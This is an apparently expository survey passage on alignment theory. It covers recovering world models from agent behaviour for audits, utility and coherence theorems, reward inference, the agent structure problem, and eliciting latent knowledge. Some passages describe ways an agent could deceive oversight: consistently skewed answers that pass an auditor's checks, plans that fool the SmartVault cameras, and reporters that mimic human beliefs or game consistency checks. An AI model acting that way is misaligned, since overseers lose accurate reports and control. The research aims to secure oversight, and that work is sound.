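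Yamin and colleagues also proved that the local transition probabilities can be decoded from the agent's memory, but they assumed that the memory already determines the value of each action for a set of probe goals. Those values are averages over the possible next states, so the proof assumes most of what it concludes. It also assumes something about the agent's internals, whereas Richens and colleagues assume only competent behaviour. In the experiment, a decoder trained on a recurrent network's memory mispredicted the next state at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common one.

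### What it means to contain a model

Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. For example, a lookup table that lists the best first button for every either-or goal would satisfy the theorem's premise. An auditor could recover the same probabilities from it, even though using the table involves no planning.

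The whole model also need not be present in the agent's activations at any one moment. Answering one question takes only one comparison, such as whether the door is more likely to open at most 30 times or more than 30 times. The full set of probabilities appears only in the agent's choices over many goals. In a neural network, the information must therefore be in the weights, but the activations during a single task may contain only the small part that task needs.

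The recovery is more convincing than some results from powerful probes because the querying procedure contributes little itself. It is given the names of the states and actions and can count, but it has no data about the environment. Each query yields one bit, and all the information about the door comes from the agent's answers. Sutter and colleagues matched algorithms to random networks, but an experimenter could not get the same estimates here from an untrained agent.

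Much of the theorem's conclusion is already contained in its premise, because an agent that handles these either-or goals well is in effect correctly judging whether a probability is above or below *k*/*m*. People rarely ask a robot to make sure that a door opens at most 30 times in 100. A robot could be excellent at every errand people give it and still choose badly between the two buttons, and then the theorem would not apply to it. Richens and colleagues note that their proof needs only a small subset of all possible goals, and they expect other sets of tasks to work too. If someone found such a set among the tasks people give to agents, the theorem would apply much more widely.

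The size of the environment is another obstacle. An environment described by 300 yes-or-no facts has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, too many for an agent to practise every transition or for an auditor to test them all. A real agent probably generalises from one part of its environment to another, and its competence will vary from part to part. The theorem still applies to any single transition if the agent does well on the goals about it, so an auditor could test only the few transitions that matter.

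### What a safety auditor could do with it

Several proposals for AI safety need a model of the environment to check an agent's plans before it carries them out. People may not have such a model in fields where the agent knows more than they do. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting one from the agent, and point out that its guaranteed accuracy rises as the agent gets better at long tasks. The procedure needs no access to the agent's weights, so an outside auditor could use it even when a company keeps them private.

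The auditor would get a table of probabilities for moving between states the auditor had named in advance. The table would omit any variable not on that list, however important it is to the agent's decisions. The table is also least reliable for rare events. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 times, even an optimal agent will bet on no accidents in 100 attempts, and the auditor will estimate the risk as zero. The agent's choice reveals the risk only when there are at least 693 attempts, which requires a goal of depth 1,387. An agent with a high failure rate could hide the risk for longer without violating the premise.

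A variant of the theorem may be more useful for finding mistakes. If the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. The auditor could then compare the model with observed frequencies to find where the agent is wrong about the world. This variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it no longer proves that one is necessary.

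Both versions assume that the agent pursues whatever goal the auditor gives it. If the agent deliberately chose the wrong button, the procedure would return wrong numbers without warning. The auditor could check that the estimated probabilities of all the results of one action add up to about 1, and could include some transitions whose probabilities are already known. But an agent that consistently acted as if the door opened half as often as it does would pass the first check, and it would pass the second if it answered truthfully about the transitions the auditor could verify.

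## Choosing consistently: whether an agent must have a utility function

An auditor who extracts a world model from an agent's choices has to know which goal the agent is pursuing. Decision theorists have long inferred goals from choices. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the option whose outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities. Several theorems show that any agent with sufficiently consistent preferences chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

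### The theorem and the money pump

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. It assumes four axioms about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with known probabilities.

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y for the agent, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
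- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after someone mixes the same chance of a third lottery into both.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then X with a small enough chance of Z is still better than Y, and Z with a small enough chance of X is still worse.

The theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function gives the preferred lottery the higher expected utility in every comparison. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

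Suppose a traveller likes the sea best, then the mountains, then staying at home. We can give the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If she finds a 70% chance of the sea (and otherwise home) as good as the mountains for certain, the mountains have a utility of 0.7. We can use this to work out other choices she must make. By independence, a 50% chance of the mountains is as good to her as a 50% chance of the 70% gamble, which is a 35% chance of the sea. She must therefore prefer a 40% chance of the sea to a 50% chance of the mountains.

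The theorem doesn't explain why an agent should satisfy the axioms. The usual argument is that an agent who violates them can lose things it values and get nothing in return. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. If this person will pay a cent each time to trade for a slice they prefer, a seller can swap their mushroom slice for pineapple, then onion, then mushroom again, leaving them with what they started with and three cents poorer. The seller can repeat this cycle, which is called a *money pump*.

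Yudkowsky illustrates independence with a well-known pair of choices. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both preferences. If $0 has utility 0, the first requires *u*($1m) > 0.9*u*($5m), and the second requires 0.45*u*($5m) > 0.5*u*($1m), which is the opposite inequality when both sides are doubled.

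To exploit these preferences, a dealer sets a switch to "$1 million for certain" and announces a coin toss. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails the player gets the option the switch is set to. Before the toss, the player pays a cent to move the switch to the 90% chance of $5 million. If the coin lands tails, the player pays another cent to move it back.

The player makes the second payment only if they choose afresh after the toss. A player who stuck to a plan made before the toss would pay one cent and get the lottery that looked better at the start. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that dropping independence need not make an agent exploitable, and suggests that the agents with the least reason to revise how they decide may be ones that violate the axiom.

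### What "as if" leaves open

The theorem shows that a utility function can describe the agent's choices, not that the agent stores or calculates one. Yudkowsky makes this point with a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If Robert pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child but refuses to pay $100,000 for a dialysis machine that saves three people, he could save more lives by moving money from the transplant to the machine. Unless he puts a consistent price on a life, he can generally save more lives by moving money in this way, apart from complications with very large purchases.

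But Robert may never think about a price. He may just rearrange his list until he can't see how to save anyone else. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 a life and rejects every one that costs more than $600,000, and nothing on his list falls in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 then describe his choices equally well. A lookup table of choices could also satisfy the axioms without containing a number for utility.

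The description can also be uninformative. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other. By this standard, a robot that only twitches is a perfect utility maximiser. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of people who pay an airline to fly them away and later home. They end up where they started with less money, but nobody has exploited them, because they wanted the trip. The pizza money pump works only because we assume the customer cares about the final slice and the money, not the sequence of swaps.

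Once we make an assumption of this kind, we can test for consistency. Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1 on Monday, and a shopper spends $4 on two apples. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and he spends $4 on two pears. Each day he could have bought the other day's fruit for half his money and had $2 left for more. No utility function that always increases with extra fruit fits both purchases. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains Afriat's theorem, by which a finite set of purchases fits some such utility function if and only if it contains no conflict of this kind, either between two purchases or through a chain of several.

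Andrews recommends tests like this for language models because the tests don't require correct answers for comparison. One measure of consistency is the largest fraction *e* for which no conflicts remain when we ignore every rejected alternative that cost more than *e* times the budget. The shopper scores 0.5. In a 2023 study that Andrews describes, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, although the choices involved only two goods and few budgets. A later study found that models became much less consistent when researchers assigned them expert roles, so it may make little sense to look for a single utility function across everything a model does.

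Passing such a test is little evidence that the goal is good. Any finite set of choices fits many utility functions, and Andrews notes that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

### Options that an agent cannot compare

Alignment researchers have often used money pumps as part of an argument that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. The argument assumes that these systems will avoid *dominated* strategies, meaning ones that are worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. It also assumes that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. People often add that advanced AI systems will therefore probably seek power and resist being shut down. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem supports the second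 assumption, which links dominated strategies to failing to maximise expected utility.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that lose money whatever happens, but this constrains only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

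Completeness is the hardest of the four axioms to justify. Suppose you own a Fabergé egg and someone offers you your long-lost wedding album in exchange. You might not prefer either one to the other. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to either would make you prefer it. But the dollar may well make no difference, in which case you have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. Having to choose doesn't remove the gap, since you may choose arbitrarily.

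An agent with gaps in its preferences can be money-pumped. Suppose you swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Your preferences allow both trades, but you end up with something strictly worse than what you started with. Your preferences also allow you to refuse the second trade. Thornley proposes never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one you have already turned down. An agent that follows this policy and knows in advance which trades are coming can't be money-pumped through its gaps, and never has to act against a preference.

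In the discussion below the essay, one critic replied with a theorem: if no cycle of trades can extract money from an agent, then the agent has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. The two ended up agreeing about the mathematics, though the critic thought it unreasonable to expect an English summary of a theorem to list every assumption. The critic also held that coherence alone can't show that AI is dangerous, because one must first argue that the AI will have goals.

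*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defends completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements of rationality, using a separate money pump for each. Thornley replies that the pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences. The reply seems logically correct, but it leaves open whether anyone would build such an agent or whether training would produce one.

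### Committees and contracts

John Wentworth argued in 2019 that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be viewed as a committee of *subagents*. Each subagent maximises a utility function, and the committee makes a trade only if no member objects. When its members disagree, the committee has no preference. Wentworth gave financial markets as an example.

In *Why Not Subagents* (2023), written with David Lorell, he retracted the argument. Suppose John likes pepperoni pizza best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so the committee can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

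Suppose they start half of their days with mushroom and half with anchovy. Each day brings one offer, equally likely to be a trade of their mushroom for anchovy or of their anchovy for pepperoni. With the vetoes, they never trade. If both give up their vetoes, the shares change as follows.

| Pizza at the end of the day | With vetoes | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 50% | 25% |
| Anchovy | 50% | 50% |
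| Pepperoni | 0% | 25% |

The contract replaces mushroom with pepperoni on a quarter of days and leaves anchovy as common as before, so both parties are better off on average. If pepperoni were offered three times as often as anchovy, David could keep the balance by giving up his veto with probability one third. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like these in its preferences has a reason to complete them, and so to become a utility maximiser.

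In a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley replied that the vetoes, rather than the gaps in preference, cause the loss. A committee that looked ahead would accept anchovy whenever it expected to exchange it for pepperoni. Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Petersen (2023) addressed this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* by proving that an agent with such gaps can avoid dominated plans even under uncertainty. At each point, the agent considers the plans that its preferences allow and discards any that are worse than an option it had earlier.

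Petersen also asked whether such an agent would gradually start to behave as if its preferences were complete. He compared the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but it could equally have gone to the water, so it hasn't acquired a preference. When unforeseen options appear, an agent that follows Petersen's rule may have to act as if it had filled some of the gaps in its preferences, but he proved a limit on how many.

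Within any single decision problem, though, a committee that avoids dominated plans looks like a utility maximiser. Each plan can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its expected utility for John and for David. If the committee can randomise between plans, the points fill a convex region, and every undominated plan lies on the region's edge and maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities. The weights may change from one problem to the next, so a utility function that fits the committee's choices in one problem may not predict its choices in another.

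The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use gaps in an agent's preferences to build AI systems that people can switch off. An agent with no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown would have no reason to use resources to prevent either. Thornley concedes that training might fill in the gaps of an agent that doesn't look ahead, and that an agent with gaps may have no reason to preserve them. The theorems don't show that a capable agent must have complete preferences, but the selection pressure that Wentworth and Lorell describe could still produce an agent that does.

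### Rewards and planners

Suppose an agent has a goal, which we can write as a *reward function* that scores its actions or their results. To infer the goal from behaviour, we also need to know how the agent turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this the *planner*. They show that behaviour determines neither the reward function nor the planner without an assumption about the other.

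Take an agent that can choose tea or coffee and always chooses tea.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | tea |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | tea |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards | any | any | tea |

Suppose three agents always choose tea. The first likes tea and is rational, the second dislikes tea but always acts against its preferences, and the third acts out of habit. Observing more of their choices doesn't help us tell them apart, because all three choose the same thing every time. Similarly, a father who loses at chess to his daughter may be a weak player trying to win or a strong one trying to lose. Any behaviour, however complicated, can be explained in these different ways.

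Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't pick out the right one here. The complexity of an explanation can be measured by the length of the shortest computer program that contains it. In any correct pair of planner and reward, running the planner on the reward generates the agent's whole *policy* (its rule for acting in every situation), so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The three odd pairs are close to this minimum, because a few extra lines of code turn any policy into one of them. For the rational version, the reward is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.

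If the shortest program for a person's behaviour is a million bits long and the extra lines take 200, each odd pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits. A true account of the person's wishes and biases could be at most a small fixed number of bits shorter. It may well be longer, because it has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make, and the behaviour alone does not distinguish the two. Even if simplicity did lead to the true pair, reversing both the sign of the reward and the direction of the planner would give an opposite explanation of almost the same length.

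People still infer one another's wishes fairly well, because they assume that others are built much like themselves and usually try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that such assumptions must come from somewhere other than the behaviour. The theorem covers only what we can infer from the policy, so a neural network's internal structure might supply them. The rational tea drinker and the habitual one could differ inside, for example if only one computes a value for coffee.

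### When the agent is known to be competent

If we assume the agent is rational, we can rule out the anti-rational and habitual planners, but a preference for tea over coffee still fits rewards of 1 and 0 just as well as rewards of 100 and 99. Knowing how often the agent makes mistakes can narrow down the rewards. If it chooses each drink with probability proportional to *e* raised to the reward, then choosing tea 73% of the time means tea's reward is higher by 1. We still can't learn the absolute level, because adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

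Joar Skalse and colleagues have classified how much each kind of data leaves undetermined about an agent's rewards, and which of the remaining differences matter. Some differences are harmless. Suppose a courier can travel through the park for a reward of 10 on arrival, or by road for a reward of 8. Splitting the park reward into 4 on entering and 6 on arrival, and the road reward into 7 on joining and 1 on arrival, leaves both totals unchanged, so the courier should still take the park.

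Other differences matter as soon as the environment changes. Suppose pressing a button turns on a red or a blue light with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either colour, and another gives 2 for red and 0 for blue. Both average 1 per press, so they lead to the same behaviour. If someone rewires the button so that the light is always blue, a press is still worth 1 under the first function but nothing under the second. Someone who had inferred the wrong function could badly mispredict how the agent will act.

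*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that knowing an agent's utility function may not be enough to predict its behaviour in a new environment. The paper assumes that the agent maximises a known utility according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where we observed the agent. But we don't know what the model implies about other environments.

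Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, two of which have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works on both of these and treatment 0 on only one. Each treatment also works on one of the other three types. The developers now want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives them all good blood pressure. Which treatment will it prefer?

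For the two types whose blood pressure was already good, the drug changes nothing, and treatment 1 has an advantage of one type in five, or 0.2. For the other three, nobody has seen how either treatment works with good blood pressure. The AI may believe that treatment 1 would work on all three and treatment 0 on none, or the reverse. Its estimate of treatment 1's overall advantage can therefore be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues describe two models that fit all the observations. In one, treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time. In the other, the rates are 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0.

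The same calculation shows when prediction is possible. If four fifths of patients already had good blood pressure, and treatment 1's advantage among them came to 0.3 of all patients, the unknown fifth could change that by at most 0.2. The advantage would lie between 0.1 and 0.5, so an observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that this bound is exact, meaning that whenever it doesn't rule out a decision, some model that fits the data would make the AI choose differently. A safety guarantee can be useful even if it only rules out a dangerous action.

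They also prove that nobody can infer from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful. In the original data, for example, each treatment cures one of the three types of patient with poor blood pressure. Whether treatment 1 harms any of these patients depends on whether both treatments cure the same type. If they do, giving treatment 1 deprives none of these patients of a cure, but if they don't, it leaves one type ill that treatment 0 would have cured. Each patient receives only one treatment, so the records are identical in both cases, and an AI would act the same way whichever it believed.

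### Whether an agent needs agent-like parts

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and the question is still open. Such an architecture would contain a goal, a model of what each action leads to, and a search that uses the model to find an action that serves the goal. The theorems on world models go some way towards showing that an agent has the model, and the representation theorems describe the goal. Neither set of theorems shows that these parts exist separately inside the agent or that a search connects them. Researchers call this remaining question the *agent structure problem*.

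Any theorem must limit the agent's size to exclude lookup tables. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth expects the answer to be yes for large agents that evolve in complex enough environments. One of his reasons is that a choice made during training has to work in every environment the agent may meet, whereas a choice made while acting can use what the agent has just observed. If the best action varies a lot and the observations predict it, a compact agent does better by working out its choice as it acts.

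Another reason concerns *modularity*, the division of a system into parts with few connections between them. Simulated evolution has produced modular systems when the goals varied in a modular way. Wentworth adds that selection tends to find *broad* optima, where small changes to the design do little damage, and argues that these favour modular designs. In one calculation, he considers two parameters with curvatures *a* and *b* and an interaction *c*, uses the determinant *ab* − *c*² as a measure of breadth, and concludes that an optimum is broadest when *c* is small.

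That calculation gives the opposite result. The area in which performance stays within a fixed distance of the optimum is proportional to 1/√(*ab* − *c*²), so it grows with the interaction *c*. With *a* = *b* = 1, raising *c* from 0 to 0.8 makes the area two thirds larger. His other arguments for modularity don't depend on this one, but they are informal.

In 2024 Alex Altair proposed a way to state the problem formally. It requires a class of environments, a measure of performance across them, a limit on the length of the agent's program, and a measure of how closely the program's structure resembles that of an ideal agent. The goal is to prove that every program that is short enough and performs well enough must score high on the measure of structure, but Altair's proposal did not include a proof. The measure of structure is especially hard to define, because two programs can carry out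 the same steps but look completely different.

The game of Nim shows why a limit on length isn't enough. Two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Write each heap's size in binary and count the 1s in each column. A player who always leaves an even number of 1s in every column will win. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, and reducing the first heap to 1 makes it even. A program of a few lines can therefore win from every winnable position, for heaps of any size, without looking ahead.

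A theorem would have to assume environments varied enough that no such shortcut works in all of them. Proving that a task has no shortcut is hard, which is also why many of the results about written reasoning are conditional. Even a proof that the task requires a lot of computation would not show that the computation is a search.

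## Eliciting latent knowledge: whether a good predictor must know the facts

An overseer who cannot tell what goal an AI system is pursuing could still reject its dangerous plans if the system honestly answered simple factual questions about what those plans would do. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to answer such questions honestly. *Latent knowledge* means facts that a model uses in its internal computation but does not report in its outputs.

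### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with so many sensors and moving parts that its owner needs an AI to operate them. The AI's main component is a *predictor*, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many series of actions, people (or a model trained to imitate them) rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the series with the best rating.

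A plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage would look perfect, so the plan would get a top rating. The owner could install more cameras, but the search might then find a plan that fools all of them. Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on an arms race against one's own AI, so they would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there. They expect it to know, because it would be hard to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond without working out what the thief did to the camera.

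We can argue this by comparing two plans. Plan A stops the thief, while Plan B lets him swap the diamond for a picture, which may tear later. The footage is the same under both plans until noon.

1. At noon the diamond is on its pedestal under plan A and gone under plan B.
2. Some later footage has a different probability under the two plans, because the picture can tear only under plan B.
3. The predictor gives the right probabilities for later footage under both plans.
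4. If the predictor carried the same internal state forward from noon under both plans, it would give the same probabilities for the afternoon.
5. So its internal state at noon differs between the two plans.

This is the argument for causal states, applied to a fact about the world. It shows only that the predictor has different internal states for these two plans. If premise 2 holds for *every* pair of plans where one keeps the diamond and the other loses it, then no internal state occurs both when the diamond is present and when it is gone, so a decoder for the diamond's presence exists in principle.

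Premise 2 fails for a thief who leaves no trace. If the picture never tears and nobody ever looks behind it, the two plans lead to the same footage forever, and a perfect predictor may treat them alike from noon onwards. It still had to work out from plan B that the camera would show a diamond, most naturally by inferring that the thief put up a picture. But the argument does not establish that the predictor processes the plan this way. A lookup table, or a learned rule that such actions lead to footage of a diamond, would predict just as well, so the argument gives less assurance the better a thief hides the theft.

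If losing the diamond rarely leaves a visible trace, a predictor gains little by tracking whether it is lost. Suppose half of the plans in the training data lose the diamond, and the picture tears in 1% of those cases. A predictor that ignored whether a plan loses the diamond would forecast a tear with probability 0.5% every time, which would raise its average log loss by only about 0.005 bits per video.

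The argument also leaves open whether the predictor has anything like our concept of a diamond in a room. Christiano and colleagues imagine an owner who thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country", and a predictor with a separate variable for what is at each point in space. A short procedure can translate between the two. But a predictor might forecast human affairs from unfamiliar regularities that aren't defined in terms of individual people, in which case a translation may be long or hard to find. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

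Sometimes the human concept is wrong. Suppose the overseers believe that miasma (bad air) causes flu, and the AI knows about viruses. The AI should probably agree that there was miasma at a party if ten guests caught a virus there, but not if someone poisoned them. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside. They ask only for answers that would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened, and think this may be enough to keep people safe while they work out the harder questions.

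*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also has no formal definition of what a model knows. It lists signs that together strongly suggest knowledge, including that the fact has observable effects, that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks it, and that the model predicts well because of this correlation. The last sign requires the model to use the information, which the numbered argument can't show.

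### Two reporters with the same answers

If the predictor does know the facts, its owner could try to get them by adding a *reporter*, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. The owner would train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence, such as questions about footage from a weak AI whose plans are easy to follow, and hope that it also answers harder questions honestly.

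Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe. When asked whether the diamond is in the room, they answer as follows.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Translator | Simulator |
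|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| The thief takes the diamond openly | an empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| The thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | an obvious photograph | no | no | no |
| The thief puts up a flawless picture | the diamond | no reliable label | no | yes |

The two reporters give the same answer wherever people can label a case reliably, so more such labels cannot separate them. Mistaken labels favour the simulator. If misleading pictures cause people to mislabel 20 cases in 10,000, the translator matches 9,980 of the labels and the simulator matches all 10,000. An owner who relied on the simulator would again reward the search for finding plans that fool people.

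The necessity argument doesn't help here, because even if it proved that the predictor represents where the diamond is, the reporter could still do perfectly in training without using that information.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues looked for a better training method through a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a situation where it would produce a bad reporter. The situation only has to be possible, because they want a method that still works on systems far more capable than today's. To keep the cases simple, they assume that the predictor and the humans both reason with *Bayes nets*, networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. They admit that real predictors are messier, but doubt that this would make honesty easier to train.

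The builder first proposes better training data. The person operating the vault could try to fool the camera and then supply the label, instead of leaving the labeling to an observer. There might be a hundred software weaknesses that a person could exploit, and the operator uses one that the observer doesn't think of, so the observer sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now makes errors in training. A reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, makes no errors in training, but it would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

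AI assistants could teach people that physics. The breaker replies that training a network may be a much more efficient way to gain predictive power than doing science. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, so the assistants may not have enough to teach everything the predictor knows. The builder then suggests searching directly for whatever change in people's beliefs would make them the best predictors. But the best beliefs for predicting footage might not include the concept of a diamond, and people who adopted them could no longer say whether the diamond was there.

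The remaining proposals keep the training data unchanged and add a penalty, so that training prefers the translator even when both reporters give the same answers. A penalty on complexity might do this, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human beliefs, while the translator only has to locate a few concepts. But the translator may have to grow with the predictor, while the simulator stays the same size. A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, because looking through a predictor with 10¹³ variables could take longer than simulating a person. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, so sufficiently hard training questions might favour it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* leaves this possibility open.

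Another penalty would apply to reporters that depend on late stages of the predictor's computation. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, whereas the simulator also needs the predicted footage, which shows whether the picture tears. The breaker imagines a thief who puts up a flawless picture and only then decides whether to steal. Once the picture is up, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe remains undecided. A reporter that answers "yes" at that point answers earlier than the translator, so it would incur a smaller penalty.

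The builder could also penalise reporters that work with many predictors. The translator depends on details of one predictor, such as whether its 38th variable equals its 187th, while the simulator works with any predictor that outputs footage. But a simulator could check whether it is reading the expected predictor and output nonsense if it isn't. The check is easy if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms under a few laws would.

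The last proposal compares answers across cases. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but only one leaves visible signs of tampering. A simulator would report tampering only for that one, and the difference should look suspicious. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent to a human checker. How hard that is depends on the checker, not on the predictor's size, so for a large enough predictor it may be easier than translating. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats this counterexample as far from watertight. It also considers asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent, which resembles the later no-coincidence conjecture about reasons for surprising regularities.

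These counterexamples show only that nothing yet rules out ordinary training producing a simulator. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works in every case. The Alignment Research Center later held a prize competition. In the first round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 for proposals from eight of them.

### Searching for truth by its logic

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels. They reasoned that truth obeys logical rules that few other features of a network would obey, such as the rule that if a statement is true, its negation is false.

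Their method, *Contrast-Consistent Search*, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and completes it once with "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both texts, and a linear probe turns the activations for each into a probability that the text is true, *p⁺* for "Yes" and *p⁻* for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise

[*p⁺* − (1 − *p⁻*)]² + min(*p⁺*, *p⁻*)²

averaged over all questions. The first term is the *consistency loss*, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the *confidence loss*, prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

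| *p⁺* | *p⁻* | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before training the probe, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could just detect whether the last word is "Yes" or "No".

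The researchers tested six models on ten sets of questions. One model had already trained on most of these sets. Across the other five, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, after correcting for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with the right labels. As the last two rows of the table show, the loss is the same if the probe's true and false labels are swapped, so the researchers counted whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

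They also tried to make a model's answers differ from what it knows by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions, hoping that the model would imitate them. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 82%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, which weakens the evidence. The study did not test models that were lying.

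A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. For example, a probe could output *p⁺* = 1 and *p⁻* = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the others. Both terms of the loss would then be zero. The same is true for any other rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. A second theorem shows that, with a slightly corrected loss, we can change any probe's answers to whatever we like without changing its loss, by subtracting both of its probabilities from 1 on each question where we want the opposite answer.

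The theorems prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express most of them, just as Sutter and colleagues could not match every algorithm to every network when they restricted the decoder. Experiments are needed to find out what a restricted probe learns in practice.

Farquhar and colleagues tested probes on a model that had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they ended half the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", many of the probes learned to detect the word with 100% accuracy, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, they added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to the prompt. The probes learned to detect Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, they wrote in the prompt that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes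 capitalism. Almost half the probes gave her wrong answers about companies and the right answers about everything else.

The consistency probe's answers were similar to those of a much simpler method, which uses no logic and finds the direction in which the activations vary most. This suggests that the probe found whatever was most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference between the two texts, and that the method then implicitly assumes the next most salient one is knowledge.

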